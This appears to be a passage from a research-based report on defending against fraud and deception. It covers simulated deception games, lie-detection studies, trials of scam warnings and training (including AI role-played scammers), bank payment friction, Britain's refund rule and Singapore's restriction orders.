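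With one choice of settings, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and pay more to do so.

In the row-and-column game, the defence helped a level-2 row player who was bluffing a level-3 column player. Without it, the row player attributed the column player's odd choices to random error and kept losing. The defence led the row player to recognise that no level-1 opponent would play that way and to switch to the row whose worst outcome was least bad. In table A this is the top row, which an honest player would choose anyway. The column player's best reply was the middle column, and both scored 0 from then on.

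### How the tests fail

The defence can make the outcome fairer but leave the receiver with less money. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half compared with having no defence, because the receiver refused money it would otherwise have accepted. Strict settings also caused false alarms with senders who really were random. These senders offer half the money on average, so a receiver who refuses all their offers gives up a lot. No single group of settings worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive version of such a test in people could look like paranoia.

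A manipulator who knows the tests can also behave just well enough to pass them, as the senders did for as long as it benefited them. The row player in the worked example profits without ever acting out of character, although Alon and colleagues argue that deceivers must do so at some point to profit. The row player picks the bottom row 12 times, as an honest player with table B probably would, and the column player still loses 42 points. Only the score would reveal the deception, and the column player can't see the score until the game is over.

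Long cons can pass both tests for months because nothing looks abnormal until the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, and by then most of the harm has happened.

These simulations had no human participants. The simulated receiver knew precisely how each ordinary kind of sender behaves, while someone new to online dating or cryptocurrency may have little idea what is normal. The threat to walk away would also deter a real fraudster less than it deterred the simulated sender, who had only one receiver, because a fraudster with thousands of targets can move on to the next one. Walking away still limits the target's losses.

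Another defence is to reason more deeply. Saad and colleagues trained a small language model to reason about what each player believes and wants others to believe in Avalon, a game in which two of the players are secretly saboteurs. In 25 new games with AI-written dialogue, the best version correctly named both saboteurs 18 times, compared with 12 for the untrained model given the same instructions. Results were mixed in 20 games between people. Trained versions named both saboteurs correctly in 20% to 47% of games on average, and the untrained model did so in 20% or 40%, depending on its instructions. Even if such training improves, a deceiver could respond by reasoning one step further.

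### Checking outcomes instead of guessing motives

People usually discover lies from evidence rather than from the liar's manner. *In their own words*, a study of victims and near victims of fraud, cites a survey that asked people how they had found out about a lie. Information from a third party accounted for 32% of discoveries, physical evidence for 18% and an unprompted confession for 8%. People noticed only 14.9% of the lies when they heard them. The survey leaves out lies that nobody discovered, so the share of all lies that people notice on hearing them must be lower.

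A claim can also be suspicious because it is unlikely. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports experiments in which people could judge a statement partly by how probable the reported outcome was. Those who relied less on this probability were worse at detecting lies. Poor lie detectors also relied too much on their own behaviour, since participants became more suspicious of others when they had just lied themselves.

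A target can use the same approach without knowing what the other person wants. Before sending money, they can write down what should happen if the story is true, and by when. For example, a partner who says she lives nearby should be able to meet within a month, and a genuine investment platform should pay a withdrawal into the customer's bank account within its stated time. If that doesn't happen, the target stops paying, however good the explanation. Deciding in advance matters because a skilled fraudster will have an explanation ready, and people are bad at judging explanations.

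Checking an outcome helps the target only if the fraudster doesn't control it. A rising balance on a fake platform is just another message from the fraudster, and so is a call from a supposed official who confirms that the money is safe. A successful withdrawal is better evidence, but romance-baiting operators often allow small ones, so withdrawing $500 doesn't show that the target could withdraw $200,000. Checking outcomes also can't help someone who hands over everything in the first payment, because there is nothing to check until the money is gone.

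## Do warnings and training protect people?

People can check a story against its outcomes only if it occurs to them that the story might be false. Warnings and training are meant to make people more likely to suspect this. They help somewhat, but the effect in the best field trial was modest, and in most studies it faded within weeks or months.

There have been many anti-fraud campaigns but few good tests of them. The Scam Prevention Research Committee's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by American officials, companies and academics, found so little direct evidence that it also drew on research about health messages.

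### Three theories of resistance

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about how and why others try to persuade them. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright put it at the centre of a model of how people cope with sellers. In the model, a seller's words take on a different meaning once a customer recognises them as a tactic. For example, "only two left" seems like useful news about the stock until the customer recognises it as a sales line, which gives them a reason for caution. The model predicts that people who have learnt a tactic can resist it even when the product is new to them. They can still be wrong, because beliefs about persuasion can be false. Sellers also have beliefs about what customers know, and can change their tactics to suit.

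Forewarning means telling people about an attempt to persuade them before it happens. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in 1977 that forewarned people resist a message because they spend the time before it thinking of counterarguments, not because of the warning itself. If so, a warning should do little for people who are distracted or have no reason to prepare. This is a problem for fraud prevention because people don't know when a fraudster will call.

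Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack so that they resist the real one. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire tested it on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who had read weak objections along with rebuttals held on to their beliefs better under a later attack than people who had read only supporting arguments. The theory predicts some protection against new attacks as well as familiar ones, and later researchers added that people may need boosters. But McGuire's participants had a belief to defend, whereas the target of a fraud first has to notice that there is an attack.

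### Learning that you can be fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), by Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, reports experiments that taught people to judge how advertisements use authority. Participants learned that it was fair to show a real expert speaking about their own subject, but unfair to show a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the training, they found the unfair advertisements less persuasive and the fair ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the training also worked on new advertisements, and its effect lasted beyond the session and outside the laboratory.

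In the third experiment, some participants first gave their opinion of an advertisement with a fake stockbroker. The researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. This group resisted unfair advertisements the most. Simply telling participants they were vulnerable did much less, apparently because they thought the warning applied to other people.

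In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Scam Prevention Research Committee cites, 83% said that others were more likely to be scammed than they were. They could be right if a sixth of the population faced most of the risk, because the other five-sixths would then be safer than average. But nobody can predict very well who will become a victim, so few people have good grounds for putting themselves in the safer group.

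This belief is hard to change. One study that the committee cites tried four ways of telling people about their own health risks, and none made them less optimistic. Personal experience sometimes makes people less optimistic. Some employers therefore send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get a password or a click, and train anyone who clicks on the link. Like the fake stockbroker, these emails give people evidence about themselves. Frightening people may not help. When AARP told people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door whenever a telephone seller called, they were no less likely to engage with a later fraudulent offer.

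### Calling past victims

Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested forewarning on people who had fallen for telephone scams. Elderly volunteers at an AARP call centre rang them and warned them about one of two types of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who was a former professional telephone seller rang them with a mock offer, and made the same kind of call to a control group who had received no warning. The participants had not agreed to take part, so they had no reason to expect a test.

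In the Stanford Center on Longevity's study *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a research assistant told participants that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would help them apply for a fee of $279. To accept, they had to agree to receive a package with information and an invoice. Earlier warnings about either the same scam or a different one reduced the share who accepted without hesitation. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four.

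One explanation is that people forget the details of a warning sooner than its general message. But people warned about the same scam presumably heard a general message too, so it is unclear why they didn't remember that message as long. The pattern may be partly due to chance.

The longer-lasting warning, which was about a different scam, also protected people less. It increased sceptical acceptance, meaning that people had doubts but still agreed to receive the package. Some would probably have thrown the invoice away, but a real fraudster would have had their attention and another chance to persuade them. The Stanford Center on Longevity notes that a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at once.

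### Writing to past victims

The largest test on real fraud is the trial of warning letters by Langton and colleagues, which covered households whose payments to fraudsters postal inspectors had intercepted. The researchers randomly divided the households into three groups. The first received a letter from the inspectors explaining that a fraudster had nearly got their money and how to recognise such mail. The second received the same letter and, over the following weeks, a brochure inviting them to become a "Fraud Fighter", a flyer with a fridge magnet, a newspaper with victims' stories and a crossword, a brochure about the criminals and a thank-you card. The post office returned the payments to all three groups, and the control group received nothing else.

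The researchers then checked which households sent money to a mail fraudster again in the next four months, counting only the 2,253 households from which no mail had come back. "Long-term victims" here are the households that also appeared in the fraudsters' seized databases.

| | No warning | One letter | Several mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Paid again | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
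| Long-term victims who paid again once | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Long-term victims who paid again two or more times | 13.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

Several mailings cut the share of people who paid again by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one household for every 20 that received them. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The single letter's effect could be anything from a 7-point reduction to a 2-point increase, so this trial can't show that it worked.

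The reduction among long-term victims came entirely from households that would otherwise have paid once. The share who paid two or more times was the same whether households received several mailings or none. The mailings may have stopped occasional payers without affecting the people who lose the most, although there were too few frequent payers to be sure.

The trial was also smaller and shorter than Langton and colleagues had hoped, as they had wanted 10,000 addresses and a follow-up of six months to a year. The last mailings went out in early May and monitoring stopped in late July, so they can't tell how long the effect lasted. Some households were still receiving mailings while the researchers were counting payments, which may have made the effect look larger. Some payments counted in the first days may have been posted before the warnings arrived, which would have made it look smaller.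 The inspectors could detect only payments to addresses they already suspected.

The researchers removed 228 addresses from the group that received several mailings and 186 from the control group, probably because each extra mailing was another chance for mail to be returned. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the gap is still about 5 points even if nobody at the removed addresses paid.

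Only 31% of survey respondents sent the single letter, and 36% of those sent several mailings, remembered being contacted. (The researchers' text puts the figure at about 60%, but their table gives that as the share who didn't remember.) Most of those who remembered wanted another alert if it happened again. In interviews before the trial, one former victim said that a letter from the inspectors would have stopped them right away. A warning would have given little new information to another, who already suspected that the offers were fake but was so addicted to daydreaming about the winnings that they ignored the suspicion.

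### How long people remember

People who pay attention to a warning can still forget it. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, tested short online texts and videos about investment fraud. The Scam Prevention Research Committee discusses their results alongside those of other studies, all of which found that the benefit had disappeared when they retested people.

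| What people received | Tested after | Still better than others? |
|---|---|---|
| Text or video on investment fraud, with a reminder | 3 months | Yes |
| Text or video on investment fraud, without a reminder | 3 months | No |
| Text or video on investment fraud | 6 months | No |
| Tutorial in person that covered phishing emails | 6 months | No |
| Security awareness training | 1 month | No |
| Leaflet on technical-support scams | 2 weeks | No |

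The leaflet study was small, so it might have missed a modest benefit. Its result is still discouraging, because the researchers had also given participants an identity-card holder with a further warning on it. More than half still complied with a staged call that required them to enter a number from the back of the card.

Reminders seem to work as boosters, as inoculation theory suggests, but their content also matters. In an experiment the committee cites, older people who heard repeated false claims later remembered them as true. The committee therefore suggests stating the truth ("the government will never tell you to buy gift cards") instead of repeating the fraudster's story.

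### Remembering at the right moment

People can know about a scam and still not think of it when it happens. A Japanese police survey found that 70.7% of scam victims already knew the method used on them, and 67.4% had never considered that they were being scammed. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) takes these figures as a sign that forewarning often fails.

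The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out people who avoided the scam. If 90% of those people knew the method, people who didn't know it would have had nearly four times the odds of becoming victims as people who did. Knowing the method could protect people well even if many victims knew it, just as seat belts protect people even though many of those injured in car crashes were wearing them.

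Daiku and colleagues suspected that the emotion fraudsters stir up prevents people from recalling warnings. To test the idea, they invented a "black background effect". In a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, some participants read that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. All participants then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Half read it carefully, and the other half did arithmetic while reading it. Both groups rated how manipulative the advertiser was from 1 to 7.

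| | Read carefully | Did arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 5.01 | 4.47 |
| Not warned | 4.20 | 4.35 |

The warning made a significant difference only to people who read carefully. Those who said they had thought of the questionnaire while reading were also more suspicious. But people who could correctly explain the black background effect when the researchers later asked about it had been no more suspicious than those who couldn't. Recalling a warning when asked seems to differ from thinking of it unprompted.

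The experiment shows at most that distraction blocks recall, and the combined effect of warning and attention was very small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings. Nobody tried to make the participants emotional, so the experiment doesn't show that emotion blocks recall. A frightening call about an arrested grandson might interfere with memory much more than arithmetic does.

The careful readers had also become suspicious of an ordinary advertisement because they believed in an effect that doesn't exist. False beliefs about persuasion can apparently change people's judgement as easily as true ones.

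### Warnings at the moment of payment

One way to deal with forgetting is to show people the warning when they pay. But they soon stop noticing such warnings, which psychologists call habituation. According to the Scam Prevention Research Committee, people may even ignore a warning they have never seen because it resembles others. A reminder every few months can refresh someone's memory, but people learn to click away a pop-up that appears at every payment.

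Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation, and people comply more with warnings that interrupt them and require a decision. Wording matters too. Wen and colleagues' *Mental States* (2022) tested warnings on the Chinese payment service Alipay. According to the Scam Prevention Research Committee, users were less likely to ignore a warning that seemed specific to them, such as "The current transaction is highly likely to be deceptive", than a generic one.

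The study's samples are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the comparison may still be unfair. The committee calls the study an experiment without saying whether users were randomly assigned to warnings. If riskier payments triggered the specific warnings, users may have been reacting to the payment rather than the warning. Some users who heeded a warning may also have given up a genuine payment.

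A fraudster can also prepare the victim to dismiss a warning. People who had paid fraudsters with gift cards told researchers that they saw the warning signs in the shops, but that the fraudsters had coached them to ignore the signs. Fraudsters can read these signs too, so they can explain them away before the victim reaches the till. For example, the caller might say that the shop's staff are under investigation. When the victim then sees the sign, it fits the caller's story and may make the caller more believable.

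Warnings can fail even when the person asking for information is just a friendly stranger. In another experiment, a researcher asked people in a shopping area to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal details. Some people's questionnaires had a warning on every page never to share such information. These people were not significantly less likely than the others to give their bank account number.

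Several warnings during a conversation might work better than one. In the simulated scam calls in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a single warning did not significantly raise suspicion. The group warned by an AI system was the most suspicious in the fourth and fifth stages of the call. But all participants knew beforehand that the conversation might be fraudulent, and people who feel suspicious may still pay.

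### Practising against a simulated scammer

Training can also let people practise. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 144 people in China aged 50 or over read about the signs of investment and health fraud. A control group did nothing more. The others chatted with an AI model playing a scammer, advised an AI model playing a potential victim, or read a finished scam conversation. Participants then read new fraudulent conversations and chose the tactics used in them from a list of six.

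Participants who had faced the scammer or helped the victim did better than the control group, and the helpers also did better than those who had only read a conversation. The helpers may have learnt more because they saw more of the scammer's tactics. Each simulated scam contained three tactics, and all three appeared in 90% of the helpers' conversations but in only 35% of the conversations where participants faced the scammer, usually because the participant lost interest and ended the chat. Ending the chat quickly is the right response to a scammer, but it gives people less practice at recognising the tactics.

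The advantage of helping fits an older AARP field experiment, in which people who had advised others against telephone fraud became less susceptible themselves. People may accept advice about fraud more easily when they are the ones giving it.

After about a month, the groups in China no longer differed significantly. Only 84 people returned, so the study could easily have missed a lasting benefit. The trained groups had not become noticeably worse, and the control group had improved slightly. None of the tests measured whether anyone would send money.

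General digital safety courses may help older people less with fraud than with misinformation. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* (2025) compared people who had taken such a course with a control group and found that the course mainly helped them spot misinformation.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Training can appear to work by making people suspicious of everything. Suppose someone rejects 60% of fraudulent offers and 10% of genuine ones, and training raises the rejection rate for fraudulent offers to 80%.

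| | Frauds rejected | Genuine offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 80% | 24% |
| After training that improves judgement | 80% | 10% |

Psychologists measure the difference with signal detection theory. It assumes that each offer seems more or less suspicious to a person, who rejects those above some cut-off. The person's ability to tell frauds from genuine offers is:

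d′ = z(share of frauds rejected) − z(share of genuine offers rejected)

z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. d′ stays at about 1.5 in the first two rows because the person has only lowered the cut-off, and it rises to about 2.1 in the last row. If 10 of every 100 offers are fraudulent, a person with either kind of training catches two more frauds, but one whose training only adds suspicion also turns away about 13 more genuine offers.

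The call-centre experiment, the letters and the role-playing study included no genuine offers, so they can't separate better judgement from general suspicion. The experiments by Sagarin and colleagues included fair advertisements, which participants found more persuasive after training. This is good evidence that training improved their judgement, though of advertising rather than fraud.

In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested anti-fraud training with 3,000 people in India. One group spent about 15 minutes playing a phone game based on inoculation theory. The game put them through realistic scams and then explained the tactics, such as false authority and small requests that lead to larger ones. A second group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game. All three groups judged five fraudulent and five genuine scenarios before and after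 these activities.

The game improved people's ability to spot frauds more than the videos and tips did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Immediately after the training, both trained groups were also more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts, but this extra suspicion had gone by day 21. If the result is reliable, the training improved people's judgement for longer than it made them warier.

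The researchers retested only the two trained groups after 21 days, so there was no untrained group to show how much people improve just by retaking the test. The later tests also reused the same storylines with a different appearance, and some participants may have remembered them. Still, Roy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which inoculation improved fraud detection without harming trust, so training probably doesn't have to make people more suspicious.

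The harm from extra suspicion depends on what people reject. Someone who throws away every letter announcing a prize, or never buys from a stranger on the telephone, loses almost nothing, but ignoring a bank's real alert about a stolen card could be expensive. People who get a call about a stolen card can hang up and ring the number on their card. They lose a few minutes if the call was genuine, and they don't have to judge whether it was.

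## Do delays, banks and other third parties prevent losses?

A guardian is a third party, such as a relative, bank clerk or payment system, that can interrupt a fraud. Someone who hangs up and rings the number on their bank card brings in a guardian. Friction is a delay, question or extra step between making a decision and acting on it, and it often gives a guardian time to act. Both can prevent losses, but much of the support for this comes from surveys, firms' own reports or common sense. The best evidence comes from an online experiment and an evaluation of a British rule that makes banks refund victims.

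### Why an outsider can see what the target misses

A customer may send money to a new investment platform only once in their life, but their bank may notice that 30 strangers have paid the same account in a week. Bank staff are also outside the scam, while the customer may be in love with the scammer or afraid of being arrested.

Fraudsters don't choose the bank clerks and other third parties who might stop a payment. Targets select themselves by replying to a story that most people ignore, so a clerk who hears it will probably doubt it, even if the clerk is no cleverer than the target. Third parties therefore don't have to reason more deeply than the fraudster.

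Fraudsters respond by keeping guardians away from victims, as Blonger's gang did by choosing men who knew nobody in town, or by coaching victims to lie to the guardians. If a customer says the money is for a new kitchen, the bank clerk is deceived too, and the payment looks ordinary. Software that examines the receiving account is harder to fool this way because it doesn't depend on the customer's explanation.

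### An experiment with a banking app

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested friction in a mock banking app. UK participants received three payment requests: a bill for a new kitchen, a second-hand laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One, chosen at random, was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

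The researchers compared eight versions of the app. Some had prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or ringing the bank. Others gathered more information about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it seemed risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% |
| Targeted warnings | No significant change | 65% |
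| Buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Targeted warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The measure used to judge training, d′, can also separate better decisions from general caution here. If every payment not made counts as a rejection, d′ was about 0.9 with the ordinary app, 1.1 with the buttons, and 1.8 with the buttons and targeted warnings. The buttons alone mostly made people warier of all requests. Adding the warnings made them much better at telling frauds from genuine requests.

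However, the researchers had programmed the app to recognise every fraud, which no bank can do. Its only mistakes were false alarms about genuine payments in one version. The drop to 4% therefore suggests what friction could do if banks could detect fraud almost perfectly.

Messages about how much the customer could lose were less effective, cutting fraudulent payments by about 18%. They had no effect on the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared prosecution more than losing the money. They also made no significant difference when the fraud came third, which suggests people had got used to them. The combination of buttons and targeted warnings still worked then, with 1% of people paying the fraud, compared with 18% of those using the ordinary app.

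Participants weren't spending their savings, and no fraudster was on the phone urging them to ignore the buttons. An easy way to cancel should help people who already have doubts more than people who trust the caller. Someone who saved a payment for later presumably counted as not having paid, though a real customer might pay the next morning. The paper also doesn't make clear how many people dropped out. It gives the sample as about 10,000 in one place and 15,888 in another, and 8,958 people finished all three tasks.

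### Other ways to interrupt a payment

Most other measures have had weaker tests, or none. In *Authorised Payment Fraud*, Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) describe 15 measures that governments and companies have widely adopted, but deliberately don't judge which ones work, partly because success depends on many local conditions.

**Checking the payee's name.** British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The check should catch a fraudster who poses as the customer's builder but supplies his own account number. It can't help when the customer expects to pay a stranger, or first moves the money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, where the name will match. The fraudster can also invent a reason for a mismatch. Akesson and colleagues note that the check prevents some impersonation, but they didn't measure how much.

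**Asking questions.** Some banks have specialist teams who ring customers about risky payments and try to make them reconsider, which the banks call "breaking the spell". The evidence that this works comes from the banks. The questions may also come too late. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for Britain's payments regulator, points out that by the time people pay, they may have committed themselves and want to finish quickly. A warning on the marketplace or messaging app might reach them sooner.

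Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days. A hold should work best against frauds that depend on haste or panic, since a frightened customer may calm down or talk to someone. It may do little against a long con, because a victim who has trusted someone for six months will probably still trust them a few days later, and the fraudster can send reassuring messages throughout the delay. Banks have said that holds reduce fraud, but no one seems to have tested this by holding some suspicious payments and not others. Axiom Economics acknowledges that there is relatively little research on whether such measures work outside experiments.

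**Calling a trusted contact.** American brokers have to ask customers for the name of someone they can contact if they suspect exploitation. This lets the broker reach someone the customer trusts even when a fraudster has isolated the customer, provided that the customer named the contact before the fraud began. The case for the measure rests mainly on this reasoning rather than on measured results. The call can also backfire, because the contact is sometimes a relative who is stealing from the customer.

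In a 2019 evaluation by Virginia Tech, bank employees who had taken AARP's training course saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained employees did. That is encouraging, but one or two very large payments can dominate such a total. It is also hard to know what customers would have lost if nobody had stepped in, and official figures have the same problem. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* credits the force's Anti-Scam Centre and its partners with helping victims avoid at least S$127.1 million in potential losses in six months, but some of those victims might have stopped by themselves.

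A cooling-off period lets customers cancel after they have agreed to buy. In the United States, people usually have three business days to cancel a purchase of $25 or more from a seller who came to their home, and in Britain they usually have 14 days. The idea is that customers will think more clearly once the seller has left. But the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses and found that few customers cancelled. Most may have been happy with what they bought, or they may have forgotten, felt embarrassed or not known that they could cancel.

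A cooling-off period is weaker than a hold because the sale stands unless the customer cancels it, whereas a hold keeps the money where it is. A right to cancel is also useless against a seller who has disappeared with the money, so cooling-off periods work much better against high-pressure selling than against fraud.

### Making banks pay

A bank that doesn't refund victims has little financial reason to prevent authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment. English law also gave banks little reason to prevent it. In 2018, a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. She believed she was protecting the money and confirmed to the bank that she wanted to send it. In Philipp v Barclays (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the bank had no duty to refuse, because a bank's basic duty is to carry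 out its customer's clear instructions promptly. The court left open whether Barclays should have done more to recover the money afterwards.

Since October 2024, a British rule has made banks and other payment firms refund eligible victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who weren't careful enough, unless a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the fraud. The rule excludes money sent abroad, so it would not have covered Philipp's payments.

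The rule compensates victims and also gives banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent payments. If a customer is about to send £1,000 to a fraudster, the customer's bank and the bank that holds the fraudster's account each save about £500 by stopping the payment. They would save nothing if neither had to refund victims. The change matters especially for the bank that holds the fraudster's account, which seldom paid anything before.

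Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, covers the rule's first year. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the British term for this type of payment.)

| | Before the rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Fraud per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
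| Fraud involving payments abroad, per year | £21 million | £60 million |
| Fraud involving cryptocurrency exchanges, per year | £59 million | £153 million |

Frontier Economics estimates that, after seasonal adjustment, the value of fraud through Britain's main instant-payment system was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%.

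Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to do better in the next. But the worst firms' rates were at least 25 times those of the best, which is hard to explain by a single bad year. Interviews also support the explanation. One firm that hadn't previously refunded most victims said the rule was the main reason it invested in new detection software, payment holds and warnings.

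It is less clear that the rule was worth the cost. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The evaluation also considers adding £18 million for frauds that victims hadn't yet reported, and subtracting the £39 million rise in fraud involving payments abroad. With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, if the rule caused all of that rise. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, since fraud might otherwise have grown.

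The rule also does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, a common route for romance-baiting. Fraud of this kind was growing before the rule began, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from fraudsters avoiding British bank accounts. The evaluation provides little evidence about long cons in general, because its main estimate counts only frauds that victims reported within six months. One firm that represents victims finds that they take up to 18 months on average to report investment frauds.

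Newer figures are worse. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) covers the increase in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further rise of 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. These figures come from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, which counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Some claims closed in early 2026 may concern payments made before the rule. UK Finance also includes payments abroad and by larger businesses. Still, two increases in a row make it doubtful that the fall in the first year lasted.

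UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims without stopping fraud, and that social media companies should face tougher duties. Banks have a financial interest in having others share the cost. Still, the argument that bearing losses gives banks a reason to prevent fraud applies equally to a company that carries a fraudster's advertisements and loses nothing when its users are robbed.

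Frontier Economics found no sign that people take less care when they expect a refund, though only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the rule's first 18 months (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). That is weak evidence of how careful customers were, because banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove. The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on the rule in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

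### When victims refuse to stop

Banks' questions and warnings leave the final decision to the customer. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police temporarily override that decision. If they reasonably believe someone will send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts. The power is meant for people who still trust the fraudster after everyone else has failed to persuade them.

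According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), these restriction orders normally go to the seven main retail banks and stop transfers, cash machine use and all credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for about six months in all. The account holder can ask the police for access to money for bills and daily expenses. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

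Singapore's police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in effect, two had reached the maximum length, and the police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

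The police seem from those numbers to have used the power sparingly, but the numbers don't show whether it works. An order can stop a transfer from the banks it covers, but the person might still pay with cash borrowed from a friend, or wait until the order ends. The two orders that ran to the six-month limit are the most worrying, because the police had apparently still not decided that those people were safe. Someone would need to check what people did after their orders ended to find out whether the orders prevent losses or only postpone them.

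Reported scams in Singapore fell 14.4% from a year earlier to 16,821 in the first half of 2026, and losses fell 17.9% to S$410.6 million. A dozen of these orders can't account for nearly 3,000 fewer cases. The Singapore Police Force attributes the improvement to other measures, including instructions to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, restrictions on services for suspected offenders, and public education. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of cases, so most frauds still involved a payment that a bank or other third party could try to stop.

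In August 2026 the government introduced the *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, which would let police order companies to disable bank, telephone and online accounts that police suspect are involved in scams. Prevention would then depend less on victims and more on disabling the accounts fraudsters use.

### The cost of stopping honest payments

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate detector stops many honest customers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 80% of frauds and only 0.5% of honest payments. The software would flag about 60 honest payments for every fraud it caught.

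| Out of a million payments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 |
| Honest | 5,000 | 994,900 |

The bank would flag about 62 honest payments for every fraud. A brief question would annoy the customers making them, but a four-day hold could make a house purchase fall through or leave a small business unable to pay its staff.

These drawbacks are a reason to use stronger checks only where the risk is higher. A bank could ask a question about each of the 5,080 flagged payments, call the customers whose answers raise concerns and hold only the few payments that still look suspicious. The experiment by Akesson and colleagues supports targeting, since people made more genuine payments when the app left out unnecessary warnings. The researchers think their figures overstate how many genuine payments the buttons would deter, because participants knew that some requests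 might be fraudulent.

The burden in Britain seems modest so far. Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for riskier customers and payments, but use of the instant-payment system kept growing. That growth could hide repeated delays for a small group of customers, such as people who regularly send money to family abroad.

### Whose decision is it?

The autonomy objection is that adults are entitled to do what they like with their own money, including wasting it. People lawfully gamble away their savings and lend to unreliable relatives. If the police may block a transfer because they think it foolish, it isn't obvious why that power should be limited to fraud. The police can also be wrong, and even when they're right, a person who needs permission to spend their own savings has lost something important.

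One reply is that stopping a deceived person respects what they want. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone may seize a man who is about to step on to a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a victim who thinks she is investing in a real company doesn't want to give her savings to criminals.

But Mill thought that if the danger is uncertain, others should only warn the man and let him decide. That makes restriction orders harder to defend, because Singapore's police act on a reasonable belief, and by the time they issue an order, the person has heard the warnings and rejected them. The woman who kept paying "Donnie" is an even more difficult case, because she half knew that he didn't exist. It is hard to say that she was simply mistaken, as the man was about the bridge.

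For her, the stronger argument is that a delay does less damage than a payment to a fraudster. Someone who has to wait 30 days to make a genuine investment can usually still make it, though perhaps on worse terms. Money sent to a fraudster is mostly lost. In Britain, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. This argument justifies short orders better than long ones, and it depends on the person being able to pay their bills in the meantime. Singapore allows this only through individual requests to the police. The government has put off letting people continue regular payments or spend up to a limit, because banks would have to make major changes to their systems.

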